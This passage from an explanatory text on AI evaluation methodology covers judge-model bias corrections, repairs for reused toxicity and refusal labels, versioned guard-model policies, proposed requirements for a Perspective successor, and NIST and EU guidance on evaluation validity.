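Comparing two chatbots is riskier than estimating one rate, because developers are tempted to measure the judge's errors on one chatbot's answers and apply the correction to both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with exam questions that have known answers. One language model, Mistral Large, judged the biology answers of two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

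| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction roughly doubled the error, and its entire interval favoured the wrong model. Separate corrections avoided that, but one was too imprecise to be useful and the other exaggerated Gemma's lead.

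Fiedler explains the failure with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

A similar J for both models is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that one correction will work for both. In maths, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J wasn't statistically significant. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. These are exam answers, but safety judges could easily have the same problem. A judge may catch most of one chatbot's harmful answers because they are crude, but miss most of another's because they are polite. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity,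 specificity and J for each model, and making a weaker claim if they are poor. Switching to whichever method gives the most convenient result doesn't solve the problem.

### Choosing a repair

A label that fails the test may still be repairable. The repairs differ in cost and in how much of the old label's meaning, or of its comparability with earlier results, they preserve:

| Repair | Main cost | What it preserves |
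|---|---|---|
| Choose a new threshold | A few hundred new human labels | The old ranking of texts, but not comparability with old totals |
| Link two scales through anchors | Scoring a shared set of texts with both instruments | Comparison with earlier scores |
| Accept partial invariance | Several questions per text and enough data to fit a model | Comparison of group averages |
| Label old content again | Human labels for all the old texts or a sample | Comparison over time, under the new definition |
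| Give a guard model a new policy | Writing the policy and testing it | The texts and the software, but not the old definition |
| Retire the label | A new measure, and the end of the old series | Old results, for the use that the evidence supported |

A new threshold is enough when the scores rank texts correctly but the cut-off is wrong. In the earlier calculation for a website where 8% of comments are toxic, a moderator who wants to flag only comments that are more likely toxic than not should raise the Perspective threshold from 0.7 to 0.92. This repair requires scores or vote fractions, so it is impossible if the original team published only yes-or-no labels.

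Linking is useful when one tool replaces another. For example, both tools might score the same 1,000 comments, which serve as anchors. If the old scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the new ones a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, then a new score of 0.45 is half a standard deviation above the new mean and corresponds to an old score of 0.40. The conversion works only if the two tools rank the comments in nearly the same order. It also carries over the old tool's biases. After Perspective closes, researchers who want to link another tool to it will have to use the published archive of its scores.

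Partial invariance means letting the faulty questions work differently in each group while keeping the others the same. If only "Is this comment contemptuous?" has DIF between comments about Islam and football, a researcher can estimate that question's difficulty separately for each topic and still compare average toxicity. Dropping the question is simpler, but the scale would measure less of the contempt that people consider part of toxicity. Both repairs require several questions, so neither works for a single yes-or-no label.

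Relabelling old content is the best repair when the definition has changed, and a random sample can be enough. Relabelling all 10,000 comments in the invented newspaper dataset with five raters each would take another 50,000 judgements. Relabelling 500 comments chosen at random would take 2,500 judgements and estimate an 8% toxicity rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling since 2018, but not a rise from 8% to 9%.

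A label can't be repaired for a new use when J is close to zero, because no threshold or formula can extract information that the label doesn't contain. It can be dropped for that use and still kept for its original one.

### Guard models that take a policy

When a label's definition changes, an ordinary classifier has to be retrained on newly collected labels. A website using a guard model that reads a written policy could instead change its policy from forbidding all insults to forbidding only attacks on a person's religion, and get labels under the new definition the same day.

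This makes it much easier to match the label to the claim, but the guard's answers under a new policy still need checking, particularly if the policy is unusual. The website could keep 200 comments, many of them borderline, that people have labelled under the new policy, and test the guard on them before relying on it.

Hartmann and colleagues warn that comparisons are less reliable if nobody records which version of a policy the guard used. Two companies might both report that Llama Guard marked 3% of their outputs unsafe, even though one company's policy covers medical advice and the other's doesn't. A guard can also change while keeping the same name, for example if someone adds an exception for song lyrics to its prompt.

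Every policy therefore needs a version number and a date, and published results should include the exact prompt, the model version, its settings and the threshold. Saving a few paragraphs of text takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

### Ten requirements for a successor to Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for tools that replace Perspective, most of which would apply to any shared measuring tool:

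| Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric, and keep a citable version |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Use the speaker, target and earlier conversation, or report that they are missing |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report every language separately |
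| Independence | Keep the tool open source and separate from vendors and the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling scheme to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the changes made |
| Sustainability | Spread funding so that no single funder can end the service |

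Checks on reproducibility and validity probably bring the most benefit for the effort, since they mostly involve writing things down. They would have prevented much of the confusion over Perspective. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its published documentation didn't mention this, so a researcher scoring long chatbot answers could easily have missed abuse after that point. The case for testing each language is also strong. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

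The uncertainty requirement works less well for labels other than toxicity. A score of 0.5 is informative when half of readers find a joke insulting, but instructions for making a nerve agent are no less dangerous because half of readers fail to recognise them. Hartmann and colleagues accept that the requirement assumes a construct people disagree about.

Some requirements also conflict with other goals. A tool needs personal information about speakers and targets to judge context, and publishing details about the raters can expose them too. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this privacy problem. Giving everyone access to the model makes it easier to search for abuse that the model misses, so a platform might reasonably give auditors more access than it gives the public.

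Hartmann and colleagues say that no existing classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. For open guard models, the problem seems to be partly users' habits, since a laboratory can keep a copy of the model and publish its policy. Long-term funding is a harder problem, though Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, is an encouraging precedent. Hartmann and colleagues did not estimate what a successor to Perspective would cost, nor did they test any tool against the full list of requirements.

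Even a tool that met all ten requirements could be wrong for a new claim. The people who build and maintain the tool are mainly responsible for meeting the requirements, and they can't test it in every setting where somebody might use it later.

### What official guidance asks for

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the publication separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. NIST wants evaluators to state which one they are reporting and to disclose their statistical assumptions.

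NIST's guidance mostly concerns the generalisation link in a validity argument. A laboratory could follow it perfectly and report a precise refusal rate even if nonsense answers had been labelled as refusals. Still, the statistical models it recommends can help identify suspicious labels. In a test of 22 language models on science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the ratings may be inaccurate even for people.

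NIST also has a draft on running benchmarks, AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes its three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Starting with the objective fits the order of the seven steps above. TEVV-Athlon, a framework that NIST (2026) announced in August, addresses new settings more directly, since it is meant to be adapted to each application and to assess real-world effects.

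The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page requires these companies to give their full model evaluations three properties:

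- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from methodological faults. The suggested evidence includes large enough samples, checks for spurious correlations, and steps against biased labelling, such as reporting how far raters agree.
- External validity means that results are suitable as a guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
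- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The list doesn't include construct validity, although a generous reader could count a mismatch between label and concept as a methodological fault. The suggestion to report agreement between raters is useful but weak, because raters can agree perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. The request to document differences from real use is more helpful for reused labels. A company that followed it would have to disclose, for example, that its refusal labels came from chats while its product is an agent that can move money.

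### When full validation costs too much

Someone who only wants to sort a moderation queue could fairly object that all these checks would take longer than reading the queue. Small research groups may have no budget for specialists or for raters in ten languages. If validation is too demanding, many of them will skip it or stop using measures that were good enough.

The EU code allows for a version of this objection. It calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, exempts lighter, routine evaluations from its full standards, and doesn't require companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly require less evidence for a modest claim than for a sweeping one.

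The full test is also cheaper than building a new dataset. If three people each label 500 texts, they make 1,500 judgements, which is 3% of the 50,000 in the invented newspaper project. The first two steps take an afternoon at most, and sometimes they are enough to rule out reusing the labels before anyone pays a rater.

For low-stakes uses, a reasonable minimum would be:

- one sentence stating what the label is supposed to show;
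- a record of its source, definition, version, threshold and date;
- 100 texts from the new setting, half flagged and half not, which two people judge under the new definition without knowing which are which.

At half a minute per text, the reading takes each person 50 minutes. If 25 of the 50 flags turn out to be right, the true share of correct flags is probably between 37% and 63%. That range is wide, but if only 8% of randomly chosen comments are toxic, a moderator can still see that the flagged ones are worth reading first.

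A hundred texts are too few to support a published toxicity rate, a comparison between Muslims and other users, or a decision to release a chatbot. They will also probably not reveal a rare but serious failure, such as a label that misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. Projects that use labels to remove people's posts, rank companies' models or approve an agent for use in a hospital should run the full test, or limit their claims to what the smaller one can support.
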